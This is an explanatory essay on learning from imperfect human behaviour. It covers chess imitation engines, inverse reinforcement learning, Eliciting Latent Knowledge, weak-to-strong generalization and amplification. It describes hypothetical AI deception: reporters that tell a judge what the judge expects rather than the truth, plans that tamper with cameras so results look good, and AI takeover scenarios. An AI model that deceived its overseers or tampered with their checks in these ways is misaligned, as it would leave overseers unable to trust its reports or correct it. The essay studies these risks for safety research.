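Zhang and colleagues tested four versions of Allie and the original Maia in 7,483 online games against 2,412 people. The simplest version of Allie used no search. It picked each move at random, weighted by the probability it predicted that a player of the opponent's strength would choose that move. It was about an even match for players rated below 2100, but it scored only 11.1% against players rated above 2400, which is the score expected of someone rated about 360 points below them. Maia was similarly weak against these players, scoring 12.5%.

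Zhang and colleagues note that these programs blunder in ways that strong players don't. Small errors in the predicted probabilities could cause this. Suppose a strong player has a 0.5% chance of making a losing blunder on each move, and the imitator has a 2% chance. The difference would hardly affect move-matching accuracy, but over 40 moves the player would have an 18% chance of at least one such blunder, and the imitator 55%.

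The table shows the strength of each version of Allie, estimated from its results against weak and strong players:

| Version of Allie | Rating against 1100-rated players | Rating against 2500-rated players | Average gap from opponents' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search, random draws | 1134 | 2136 | 127 |
| No search, always the likeliest move for a 2500-rated player | 1799 | 2260 | 328 |
| Same amount of search for every move | 1180 | 2318 | 80 |
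| Search guided by predicted thinking time | 1196 | 2528 | 49 |

Always choosing the likeliest move prevents random slips, but it brought Allie only to a rating of 2260 against the strongest opponents. Searching for the same length of time on every move raised this to 2318. The last version searched the same amount on average but reached 2528, apparently because it searched more in positions where people stop to think.

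Falling back on maximisation worked here, because the search made Allie much stronger without lowering its move-matching accuracy. But rare, important differences from human play could easily have little effect on that accuracy, and players repeatedly complained about Allie's blunders late in the game.

Allie's losses to strong players may not come from compounding errors of the kind Ross and Bagnell describe, because a single blunder can lose such a game even if the imitator predicts human moves well afterwards. Allie's higher accuracy late in games doesn't rule out compounding either, because Zhang and colleagues measured it in games between people, not in positions that Allie's own mistakes had produced.

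## Learning goals and honest answers from imperfect people

A machine can learn from people without copying their choices. It could infer what they want from what they do, then pursue that goal better than they can. Or its developers could train it to answer questions by rewarding answers that people judge correct. Neither method requires the machine to repeat people's mistakes, but both can go wrong if it can't tell which choices and judgements are mistakes.

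Suppose a chess player leaves the queen where a distant bishop can take it. The player may not have seen the bishop, or may be willing to lose the queen, perhaps to let a child win. An assistant that takes over the game should protect the queen if the player overlooked the bishop, but let the bishop take it if the player is trying to lose.

### How assumptions about mistakes change the inferred goal

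Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring goals from behaviour. The goal is represented as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Most methods assume that people either choose the best action or follow the softmax rule, in which worse actions are always less likely.

Imagine an observer who starts out 99% sure that the player wants to keep the queen, and who assumes softmax with a sensitivity of 3. The result the player wants is worth 1 and the other result is worth 0. Under these assumptions, a player who wants the queen leaves it to be taken 5% of the time, and a player who wants to lose it does so 95% of the time. But the real player wants the queen and has a blind spot for distant bishops, so the true rate for such positions is 50%. The table shows how sure the observer remains, with and without knowing about the blind spot:

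| Times the player has left the queen to a distant bishop | Belief that the player wants the queen, assuming softmax | Same belief, allowing for the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 83% | 98% |
| 2 | 20% | 96% |
| 3 | 1% | 93% |

If a player makes the same kind of blunder three times, an observer who assumes the player's choices follow a softmax model will conclude that the player is trying to lose. In that model, each blunder is a separate accident, so a repeated one looks deliberate.

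The usual assumptions can still work well where people rarely make serious mistakes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model that learned travellers' preferences about traffic, distance, hills and scenery from 110 million Google Maps trips. The model improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

### When perfect prediction isn't enough

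In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Christiano imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. This observer could predict every choice, but would still need a way to get from the table to a reasonable account of what the person wants. Christiano thought this problem remained wide open, even though he called it "easy" because real observers also have limited data and computing power.

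For the chess player, the table would include every position in which the player leaves the queen open to capture. It wouldn't label any of these moves as mistakes.

The labels matter if the machine is supposed to do better than the person. Developers can normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of the player would give away the queen too. To play better while pursuing the same goal, the assistant has to know which parts of the player's behaviour to discard. Christiano doubted that a model of human mistakes would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. He expected simple error models to be good enough for narrow tasks such as driving, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

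### Absurd explanations that fit perfectly

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that we can't separate a person's goals from their mistakes using behaviour alone. They modelled a person as a reward function R and a planner p that turns any reward function into a way of behaving. The planner contains all the person's reasoning, biases and oversights. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) matches what the person does in every situation.

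For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. One example is a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward function is. Every goal is therefore consistent with the player's games, given a suitable account of the player's mistakes. Without further assumptions, an assistant also has no safe choice, because whatever it does, there is some possible reward function for which it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

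In science, a preference for simple explanations often rules out absurd theories. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and found that this didn't solve the problem. The table applies their explanations to the chess player:

| Explanation | What the player wants | How the player chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | To win | Looks for good moves but misses distant bishops |
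| Indifferent | Nothing | Makes these moves whatever the goal is |
| Greedy | To make exactly these moves | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | To avoid making these moves | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Reversed | To lose | Reasons as in the sensible explanation, but pursues the opposite of the goal |

All five explanations predict the same move in every position, but they imply very different kinds of help. An assistant that accepted the greedy explanation would copy the player's moves, including the blunders, while one that accepted the reversed explanation would try to lose.

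The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations are nearly as simple as any explanation that fits, for the following reasons:

1. Take the simplest explanation that fits. Applying its planner to its reward function gives the person's behaviour, so a program for the behaviour need be only slightly longer than a program for the explanation.
2. A few more instructions turn the behaviour into any of the three absurd explanations. For the greedy one, they give a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.
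3. The absurd explanations are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest one.

The reversed explanation needs only two more minus signs than the sensible one, so it is about as complex. Penalising slow programs doesn't help either, because the indifferent explanation takes hardly any longer to run than the behaviour itself.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argued, but didn't prove, that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify every bias in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds.

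One objection is that the simplest program for a person's behaviour might work by combining goals with flawed reasoning. The sensible explanation would then be the simplest, and even a slight advantage could be enough. In the usual formal version of this preference for simplicity, each additional bit halves an explanation's initial probability, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. But this does little to rule out the reversed explanation, in which the person wants to lose and chooses the worst moves for that goal, because the two explanations are about equally long.

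Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that a machine needs some "normative assumptions" about goals or rationality that it can't learn from observation. People must share such assumptions, because they often agree about one another's goals and mistakes. For example, most chess players would assume that a beginner who left their queen open to capture hadn't seen the threat.

Information about how a person reasons could also help an observer infer what they want. In one of the paper's examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand, but Bob is betting confidently. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. She calls his bet in both cases, but an observer who could see her reasoning might be able to tell which she wants. To read that reasoning from a human brain,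 the observer would first have to work out which parts represent the cards and which represent Bob.

### Learning people's errors from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested whether a modest assumption would be enough. In one version, the observer knows what the person wants in some tasks, such as chess games they are clearly trying to win, and can study their mistakes there. In the other, the observer assumes the person is close to rational.

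The researchers simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. They modeled 12 kinds of people, including short-sighted ones who saw only nearby rewards and overconfident ones who underestimated the chance of slipping. Half of the kinds also chose partly at random.

A neural network learned to plan as the person did. The researchers then looked for the rewards that would make the network behave most like that person. Finally, they measured how much of the maximum reward a good planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards:

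| What the network learned from | Reward earned, average for all 12 kinds | Reward earned, short-sighted person | Accuracy in predicting the short-sighted person's moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planners | 67.0% | 82.8% | 54.1% |
| Softmax planners | 79.7% | 77.0% | 53.5% |
| The person, in tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 81.0% | 54.9% |
| Perfect planners, then the person with unknown rewards | 86.4% | 82.6% | 56.1% |
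| Only the person, with unknown rewards | 2.6% | 2.6% | 62.8% |

On average, the programs that used a modest assumption to learn about the person's errors did better than those with a fixed model of planning. The program without such an assumption predicted the person's moves best but was almost useless at inferring what the person wanted. It earned the same 2.6% for all 12 kinds of people, which suggests that the rewards it inferred had little to do with any of them. This can happen because, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows, the network can fit the behaviour without dividing it correctly into goals and mistakes.

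The neural network planned less well than an exact planning program. For a perfectly rational person, the exact program led to 98.1% of the maximum reward, compared with 86.9% for the network that learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases. But the exact program earned only 8.7% when the otherwise rational person chose partly at random, so better planning couldn't make up for a badly wrong model of the person's errors.

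### How accurate an error model has to be

Watching a person can mislead an observer who has the wrong model of that person's errors. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. When an observer wrongly assumed softmax, its beliefs about the person's goal could end up less accurate than if it had never watched the person. The observer often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even if it got the strength wrong.

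Chan and colleagues also found that a correctly modelled irrational person can reveal more than a perfectly rational one. A rational person always takes the better of two options, however small the difference. A softmax chooser with a sensitivity of 1 takes the better option 62% of the time if it is worth 0.5 more, and 95% of the time if it is worth 3 more. The softmax chooser's choices therefore reveal how much better an option is, as well as which option is better.

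In one test, a simulated driver had to merge into traffic. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars under all four of the preferences tested. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. An observer who knew how far ahead each driver planned tried to infer the driver's preference from its behavior. The observer's log loss was 0.69 for the three-step driver and 1.38 for the seven-step driver, which is about the same as guessing among the four preferences.

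*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) measures a model's error by the KL divergence from the person's choices to the model's. It proves that when actions can vary continuously, the inferred goal can be very wrong even if this divergence is tiny in every situation. But the proof relies on an unlikely coincidence, in which the person differs from the model at exactly the actions that the observer recorded.

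Hong and colleagues then made an assumption that rules this out. Roughly, if raising the value of an outcome has made someone less likely to take an action, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. For example, a player who starts protecting the queen as its value rises shouldn't go back to neglecting it as the value rises further. The average squared error in the inferred reward function is then at most

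(2 / c) × the average KL divergence from the person to the model

Here c is a positive number that measures how clearly the person's choices identify a single goal. Halving the divergence halves the upper limit on the error.

In one test, 10 people steered a simulated spacecraft toward a landing pad. They often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer had to infer where the pad was from how they flew. Its estimates improved as its model changed from a nearly perfect pilot to one that flew like the participants. However, the researchers modeled all 10 people with a single imitator trained on their combined flights, so the test left out differences between individuals.

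This result doesn't contradict that of Shah and colleagues, whose best program at predicting moves earned 2.6%. Hong and colleagues' model specifies how the person would act for each possible goal, and they assume that the data identify a single best goal. A record of one player's games doesn't show how that player would act with a different goal. So predicting a person's choices better improves goal inference only if something else connects the model's goals to the person's. That connection can come from knowing the goal in some tasks or from assuming that people are close to rational.

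### People who are still learning

People's mistakes also change as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone improve until their average loss from mistakes approaches zero. If the person faces the same decision repeatedly, the observer can assume that the person's last action was the best one. The observer's total loss from acting on this assumption will be at most slightly larger than the person's.

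They also proved that no method can always recover the full reward function from such a learner. A chess beginner who stops leaving the queen where it can be taken evidently wants to keep it, but may value it at five pawns or nine. If the learner settles into softmax choices with a known sensitivity, the observer can estimate these values from how often the learner makes each choice.

Assuming that the last action was the best is a form of imitation, so it can't outperform the person. The guarantee also doesn't cover serious mistakes that never go away, such as always overlooking distant bishops.

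Other methods try to represent the causes of mistakes. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues infer people's goals even from failed plans by modelling people as planners who search for a while, act and then plan again. Rawat and Rust describe models in which finding out about a situation takes effort. A player who wants to keep the queen might then miss the bishop because of the effort of checking the whole board. These models estimate both the person's goal and how much effort paying attention takes, but they still assume that people weigh that effort sensibly.

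### Answering a question or predicting the judge

Similar problems arise when developers train a machine on human judgements. Suppose someone asks the chess assistant whether the queen is safe, and the assistant calculates that the queen will be lost in six moves. The developers want an honest answer, but they can train the assistant only on positions where a human judge, who can look three moves ahead, can check the answer.

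*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies a more serious version of the problem. A machine predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and people use it to find plans whose results look good. Some plans would tamper with the cameras so that everything looked fine whatever was really happening. The machine's internal calculations might represent the tampering, but people would see only the reassuring pictures.

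To get at this knowledge, developers could train a "reporter", a part of the system that answers questions using the machine's internal calculations. One kind of reporter, a *direct translator*, finds the answer in those calculations and expresses it in terms people understand. Another, a *human simulator*, predicts what the judge would conclude from what the judge would see, and gives that answer. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

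If the queen will be lost in two moves, both kinds of reporter answer "unsafe". If it will be lost in six, the direct translator still answers "unsafe", but the human simulator answers "safe" because the judge would think so. Training on more questions that the judge can answer won't distinguish the two reporters. A judge who can look eight moves ahead would catch this error, but would miss an error that depends on the assistant looking twelve moves ahead.

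If the judge sometimes gets the training answers wrong, a human simulator can do better in training than an honest reporter. Suppose the judge answers 900 out of 1,000 questions correctly. If the other 100 errors are random, no reporter can predict them, so honest answers match the judge's about as often as any others could. If the judge makes all 100 errors by overlooking distant bishops, a human simulator can match the judge on all 1,000 questions, while an honest reporter matches only 900. The danger comes mainly from systematic errors, because a machine can learn to predict them.

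### Judges who are hard to model

A human simulator has to predict what a person will conclude, which can be difficult even for a machine that is much better at the task. A direct translator can reuse conclusions the machine has already reached. If training favours simple or fast solutions, a judge who is hard to model could make honest answers more likely. Developers might make the judge harder to model by providing more time and better tools, or by choosing questions that take a great deal of reasoning, because a human simulator would have to reproduce the results of that reasoning.

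The main counterexample is that translating a machine's knowledge into an answer could be even harder than simulating the judge. A machine might represent a chess position in ways that have no simple human equivalent, so that turning its conclusions into an answer takes a long, complicated program. The judge's method might be much simpler, such as checking whether anything can take the queen within three moves. As machines become more capable, their knowledge may become harder to translate while the judge stays the same.

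A human simulator can use any shortcut that predicts the judge's conclusion, without reproducing the judge's reasoning step by step, much as Maia-3 predicts most chess moves without searching. An imperfect shortcut will sometimes score worse than an honest answer on questions the judge answers correctly, but it may score better on questions the judge gets wrong. Training could therefore favour either a human simulator or an honest reporter, depending on how common and predictable the judge's mistakes are.

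Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses another proposal, which is to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict. A human simulator bases its answers on what the judge can see, while honest answers also depend on facts hidden from the judge, so one might expect honest answers to vary more.

The counterexample is a dishonest reporter that uses the machine's internal state as a source of random numbers. It picks a situation consistent with what the judge can see and answers as if that situation were real. If the judge would consider the queen 80% likely to be safe, this reporter answers "safe" in about 80% of such positions, but not necessarily the ones where the queen is safe. This randomised human simulator is also much simpler and faster than a direct translator wherever the ordinary human simulator is.

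These counterexamples show how a training method could fail. They don't establish that real systems would learn to simulate their judges.

### Copying a weak supervisor's errors

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied a related question by having weak language models supervise stronger ones, which were fine-tuned on the weak models' answers, including the wrong ones. The stronger models generally outperformed their supervisors, so they hadn't simply learned to copy the answers. Larger models also agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller ones did.

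The researchers then changed the training to encourage the stronger model to stay confident in its own answers when it disagreed with the supervisor. With this change, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks, although its supervisor was only about as capable as GPT-2. The stronger models recovered much less of their ability when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and when solving chess puzzles with a very weak supervisor.

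Human supervisors could be easier to copy than smaller models. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably have learned a lot about human behaviour, while the models they tested may have known little about how smaller models make mistakes. Ziems and colleagues' finding that larger base models predict people better adds to this concern, because a model that already represents people's systematic errors needs less training to start repeating them.

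## How imitating humans could produce superhuman ability

A perfect copy of a person is only as able as that person. But developers can use imitation to get past this limit by pooling the choices of many people, adding search, copying a person who has AI assistants, or running many fast copies at once. These methods need very different things from the model of human behaviour.

### Averaging out mistakes

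Suppose three judges answer a yes-or-no question, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right. All three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6³), and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4), so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

If 60% of people share the same mistake, a majority vote of 101 randomly chosen people will be wrong about 98% of the time, and larger groups will be wrong even more often.

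An imitator trained on many people's choices learns what share of people make each choice. If it draws its answers at random in those proportions, it does only as well as the average of the people it learned from. If it always picks the most likely answer, it gives the one that would win a vote among them.

A setting called temperature moves the imitator between these two extremes. The program usually raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so they add to 1. If one answer has a probability of 60% and the only alternative has 40%, a temperature of 1 leaves both unchanged. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the first answer's probability to 69%, and lowering it to 0.1 raises it to 98%.

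In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect in chess. They trained three models on Lichess games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. (These ChessFormer models are unrelated to the Chessformer of Monroe and colleagues.) The models received the moves as text, without a board or the rules. To get a rating, each model played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

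At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about a 1500 level, though elsewhere the paper gives about 1450 for the first. A player rated 500 points above an opponent is expected to score about 95%. The models beat the best players in their training data only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. In games by the weakest model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model still chose the move Stockfish ranked highest only 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. Weak players often lose through a few serious blunders. Different players blunder in different ways, so a vote removes many of these mistakes.

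The third model's rating didn't exceed 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. In common positions, players' choices varied less in the training data with higher rating limits. This supports the explanation, but the measurement leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat.

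Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each version of Maia also plays better than the people it learned from. They compare it to a committee whose members' individual mistakes average out. But Jacob and colleagues observe that the advantage shrinks for versions trained on stronger players. The version trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 seems clearly weaker than those players, except in very fast games.

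Voting doesn't remove a mistake that most players make. Anderson and colleagues show a position with a tempting but wrong pawn move. Maia predicts that people will play it until they reach a rating of about 1500. A model that imitates weaker players by always choosing their most likely move would make this mistake every time. Zhang and colleagues say their results show that errors were removed, but offer no evidence of solutions that a human expert couldn't devise.

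### Combining what different people know

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended this work to knowledge. They built a large collection of facts about fictional people and places, then simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. They trained language models on paragraphs these experts wrote.

In the first experiment, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts. A model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly at low temperature. This is possible because about 20 of the 100 experts give the right answer, while the other 80 spread their answers among many wrong ones, so the right answer is the most common even without a majority. At a temperature of 1, the model was right only about as often as a single expert.

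Real people often share misconceptions, so the second experiment gave each expert particular subjects and had them write mostly about what they knew. With enough experts, the models became almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

This kind of improvement doesn't require a low sampling temperature. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's, so each averages 60% across the two. If each writes 90% of the text about their own field and the other writes the rest, a model that answers by sampling at random from the text on the relevant subject will be right 84% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3). The model has to recognise the subject, but it needs no information about the lawyer beyond what lawyers tend to write.

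The hardest questions required two facts, and no single expert knew both. For example, one expert might know which town someone was born in, and another might know which country that town is in. A model answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Its accuracy rose above 60% when it wrote down the intermediate fact first, because each step then required only a fact that some expert had known.

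These results come from invented facts and simulated experts whose gaps in knowledge suit the experiments. Abreu and colleagues also note that their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills.

### Searching from a human starting point

Search can find good choices that few people make. The restrained tree search of Jacob and colleagues, described earlier, could make chess and Go networks trained on human games both stronger and better at predicting people's moves.

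Adding a restrained search improved a Maia network's predictions most for players stronger than those the network had learned from. As people get better at chess, their choices apparently change in some of the same ways as the network's do when search is added. Search could therefore help extend a model of ordinary players toward expert play, though this doesn't show that search would keep changing the model's choices in humanlike ways beyond the level of the best humans.

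For games in which players move at the same time, the researchers developed another version. If P is the human model's distribution and Q(a) is the expected result of action a, the program looks for the distribution π that maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ × KL(π, P)

As before, λ sets the penalty for departing from human choices. For fixed values of Q, the best distribution is

π(a) = P(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ) / Σ P(b) × exp(Q(b) / λ)

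The program therefore multiplies the human probability of each action by a factor that grows exponentially with that action's expected result. If the human model gives every action the same probability, this is the softmax choice rule with a sensitivity of 1/λ.

Suppose people choose a sacrifice only 0.1% of the time, and its expected score from the search is 80%, compared with 50% for every other option. With λ at 0.1, the program chooses the sacrifice 2% of the time. This rises to 29% with λ at 0.05, and to nearly 100% with λ at 0.02. But if the human model gives the sacrifice zero probability, the program will never choose it.

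The formula uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the tree search. Jacob and colleagues chose this direction because it was easier to analyse and program, and found that the exact form of the penalty mattered less than having a reasonable one.

They tested the method in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move simultaneously and depend on one another's cooperation. They used the version in which players can't talk. For each turn, the program does the following:

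1. It takes up to 30 of the likeliest actions for each player from a network trained on human games.
2. It estimates the results of different combinations of these actions, using a second network trained on human games.
3. It repeatedly adjusts every player's probabilities in response to the others', keeping each player close to the human model.
4. It averages the probabilities from all the repetitions and chooses its action from the result.

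With λ at 0.1, the program predicted people's moves about as accurately as imitation alone, and against six copies of the imitator, it scored on average 1.4 times as much as the imitator did. With λ at 0.001, it was less accurate than the imitator, but stronger and more accurate than a similar search with no penalty. So staying slightly closer to human behaviour helped it win, perhaps because Diplomacy players have to anticipate what the others will do.

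In games against a varied group of programs, this stronger version averaged 32.9% of the points and the imitator averaged 7.9%. An equal share would be 14.3%. Two earlier programs that had learned by self-play predicted only 29.1% and 37.8% of human moves.

In all these games, the human model represented a group, so the method doesn't require a copy of any particular person. But it needs a good estimate of the result of each action. A network can learn this from records of who won a game, but many tasks have no such record. The estimate can also reflect gaps in the players' knowledge. If few players know how to punish a certain mistake, a network trained on their results may learn that the mistake is harmless.

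### Copying a person who has assistants

In his Arbital essay on the copycat, Christiano suggested that an AI could get past a person's limits by imitating a person who has help from another AI. Amplification repeats this process. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the simplest version with a model M and a person who can consult it. Developers train M to imitate the person working with M's help, give the person the improved M, and train again.

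Suppose someone wants to know which of two designs for a city's public transport is better, an example from Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. One round goes as follows:

1. The person divides the question into smaller ones, such as how much each design would cost and how many people would use it.
2. Copies of the current imitator answer the smaller questions. The person can use one answer to decide what to ask next.
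3. The person weighs the answers and chooses a design. This can involve value judgements, such as how much money a shorter journey is worth.
4. The developers record the original question and the final answer, and do the same for many other questions.
5. They train a new imitator to go directly from each question to its final answer.
6. Copies of the new imitator become the person's assistants for the next round.

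The first imitator doesn't have to be any good, because a person can ignore useless answers from their assistants and answer simple questions alone. The next imitator learns to answer those simple questions, which lets the person handle slightly harder ones.

The group being imitated can grow very quickly. If the person has two assistants and the starting model contributes nothing, the model after n rounds imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people, according to a comment on *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, an outline of Christiano's proposal. That is 1,023 people after ten rounds and more than a million after twenty.

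The same outline compares the process to AlphaGo Zero, in which a network suggests moves, a search uses the network many times to find better ones, and the network then learns to predict the result of the search. The rules of Go determine who wins, but amplification has no such outside check, so the goal has to come from how the person divides questions and combines the answers.

Christiano and colleagues tried amplification on five mathematical tasks. In one, a model had to work out where an item ends up after up to 63 repeats of the same shuffle. To find its position after 16 shuffles, the "person" asks the model where it is after 8, then where an item starting from there would be after another 8. A model that has learned to handle 8 shuffles can therefore help produce the training answers for 16.

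The models learned all five tasks almost as quickly as models trained directly on the right answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. The direct method needed tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to divide questions. However, the "person" in these experiments was a short program with a reliable method for each task, so the results don't show that people can divide real problems such as designing a transport system. In *Capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019), Christiano wrote that making a system more capable in this way appeared less tractable than the other research problems he had outlined. Whether the larger system would still behave as well as the person is a separate problem.

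### Why the target becomes harder to predict

In the first round, the imitator has to predict what one person would answer alone. By the tenth round, it may have to predict the conclusion of a thousand people's work without carrying out that work. This requires a shortcut, and some long calculations may not have one.

Mistakes also multiply. Suppose that each new question requires two correct answers from the previous imitator, and that every imitator reproduces its target's answer 99% of the time. If mistakes are independent and never cancel out, accuracy falls as follows:

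| Round | Accuracy of the person with assistants | Accuracy of the new imitator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 97% |
| 2 | 94% | 93% |
| 3 | 87% | 86% |
| 4 | 74% | 73% |
| 5 | 54% | 53% |

In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the model was always less accurate than the system it imitated. That system was slightly less accurate on each new level of question than the model was on the level below. They kept training the model on easier questions along with the harder ones, so its accuracy on the lower levels could keep improving. A person could also ask several assistants the same question, though copies with the same systematic error would all give the same wrong answer.

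The person's own behaviour also changes as the assistants improve. Someone with weak assistants asks simple questions and checks the answers, while someone with expert assistants may ask for a complete plan. To save the person's time, Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to predict which questions the person would ask and how they would combine the answers. They had to keep retraining this model because the assistants' answers kept changing. Billions of chess moves have been recorded for a model to learn from, but there is no record of how a particular person manages a thousand expert assistants until those assistants exist.

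### Running copies faster and in greater numbers

According to *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, even a copy with no new skills can have an advantage over the original person, because it can run much faster and many copies can run at once. A copy of a programmer that works 100 times as fast could do nearly two years of the programmer's work in a week.

To get this benefit, the imitator has to reproduce the work step by step, including the notes, failed attempts and corrections. A model of blitz chess can predict in a fraction of a second what someone would play after five seconds of thought. That prediction doesn't show what the same player would choose after an hour, so giving the model more time won't help unless it can also imitate an hour of thinking. Small copying errors can also build up more over long stretches of work.

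Adding copies helps most when they can divide the work. If a tenth of a job has to happen in sequence, even a thousand copies can finish it only about ten times as fast as one. Christiano and colleagues point out that assistants can also work in sequence, each starting where the last one finished. This lets them do jobs too long for one person, but it saves time only if each copy is fast.

Copies can also make repeated attempts at the same problem. If one attempt has a 5% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 99.4% chance of at least one success. This is useful only if someone can tell which attempt worked, and it doesn't help with problems the person would never solve.

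*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) examines whether training on successful attempts gets around this last limit. A language model wrote programs in a small language for transforming text, an exact checker picked out the ones that worked, and the model trained on those. It improved from round to round, but the gains didn't accelerate. Given enough attempts per problem, the original model overtook the trained one in every training run. Training made successes more frequent without expanding the range of problems the model could eventually solve. The test was small and had no person to divide up the problems, so amplification could do better.

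### What each method needs, and which mistakes remain

| Method | What the model has to predict | Mistakes it can remove | Mistakes it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the most common choice | What a group chooses most often | Random slips and individual quirks | Mistakes that are more common than the right choice |
| Combining specialists | What people write about subjects they know | Gaps in one person's knowledge | Misconceptions that specialists share |
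| Searching near human choices | Roughly how likely people are to choose each option | Mistakes whose consequences the search can see | Mistakes beyond the search or hidden by a wrong estimate of the result |
| Amplification | How a person divides questions and weighs answers | Mistakes caused by too little time, memory or knowledge | Bad ways of dividing questions, and bad judgement in combining answers |
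| Faster or more numerous copies | How a person carries out a whole piece of work | Mistakes caused by lack of time, and random slips if the copies vote | The person's systematic errors, which every copy repeats |

Averaging needs the least fidelity to any individual, and works by discarding each person's peculiarities. Search can also start from a model of a group. Amplification can tolerate differences from the person in wording or style, but the person's judgement affects the answer at every level, so a small bias in how they weigh costs against risks could influence thousands of smaller decisions. Fast copies need the most individual fidelity if they must stand in for a particular person over a long period. If any competent worker would do, a model of a typical worker may be enough.

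The methods would give different results for the pupil who writes 388 for 17 × 24 in 70% of attempts. A thousand copies of the pupil would almost certainly vote for 388. A vote of the whole class would give the correct answer, 408, if more pupils wrote it than any other answer. A search that tested answers by dividing them by 24 would reject 388. If the pupil had assistants, the result would depend on whether the pupil thought to ask one to check.

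## Whether imitation remains a route to safety

A million fast copies of a trustworthy person could do a great deal of good, provided they stayed trustworthy. The argument that imitation can make powerful AI safe has five premises:

1. The person the machine imitates would not cause a catastrophe.
2. Training brings the machine's behaviour close to the person's.
3. The remaining differences are harmless.
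4. Developers can build such imitators before anyone builds more dangerous systems.
5. Imitators still behave well when they run faster or work together in large numbers.

If all five are true, imitators could do valuable work, including research on making other AI systems safe, without anyone having to trust a machine that has its own goals. But because people are hard to predict, the imitators might not match them closely, their errors might cause harm, and they might not be ready in time.

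The main catastrophe at issue in this debate is an AI takeover. In a Toronto lecture in November 2026, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells 2026), Christiano described a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots". Anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

### What exact imitation would avoid

Developers can check that a machine's work does what they asked for, but checking that it does nothing else is much harder. In the 2018 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky gave the example of a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. Anyone can run the program and count its moves, but that test wouldn't reveal whether the program also manipulates the computer's memory to make it emit mobile-phone signals.

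An exact imitator avoids the problem. If a trustworthy programmer wouldn't hide a transmitter in the program, an exact copy of that programmer wouldn't either. Yudkowsky, who thought the overall plan would fail, considered this an advantage. He was willing to trust a few people, including Christiano, with almost unlimited power, expecting them to give it back.

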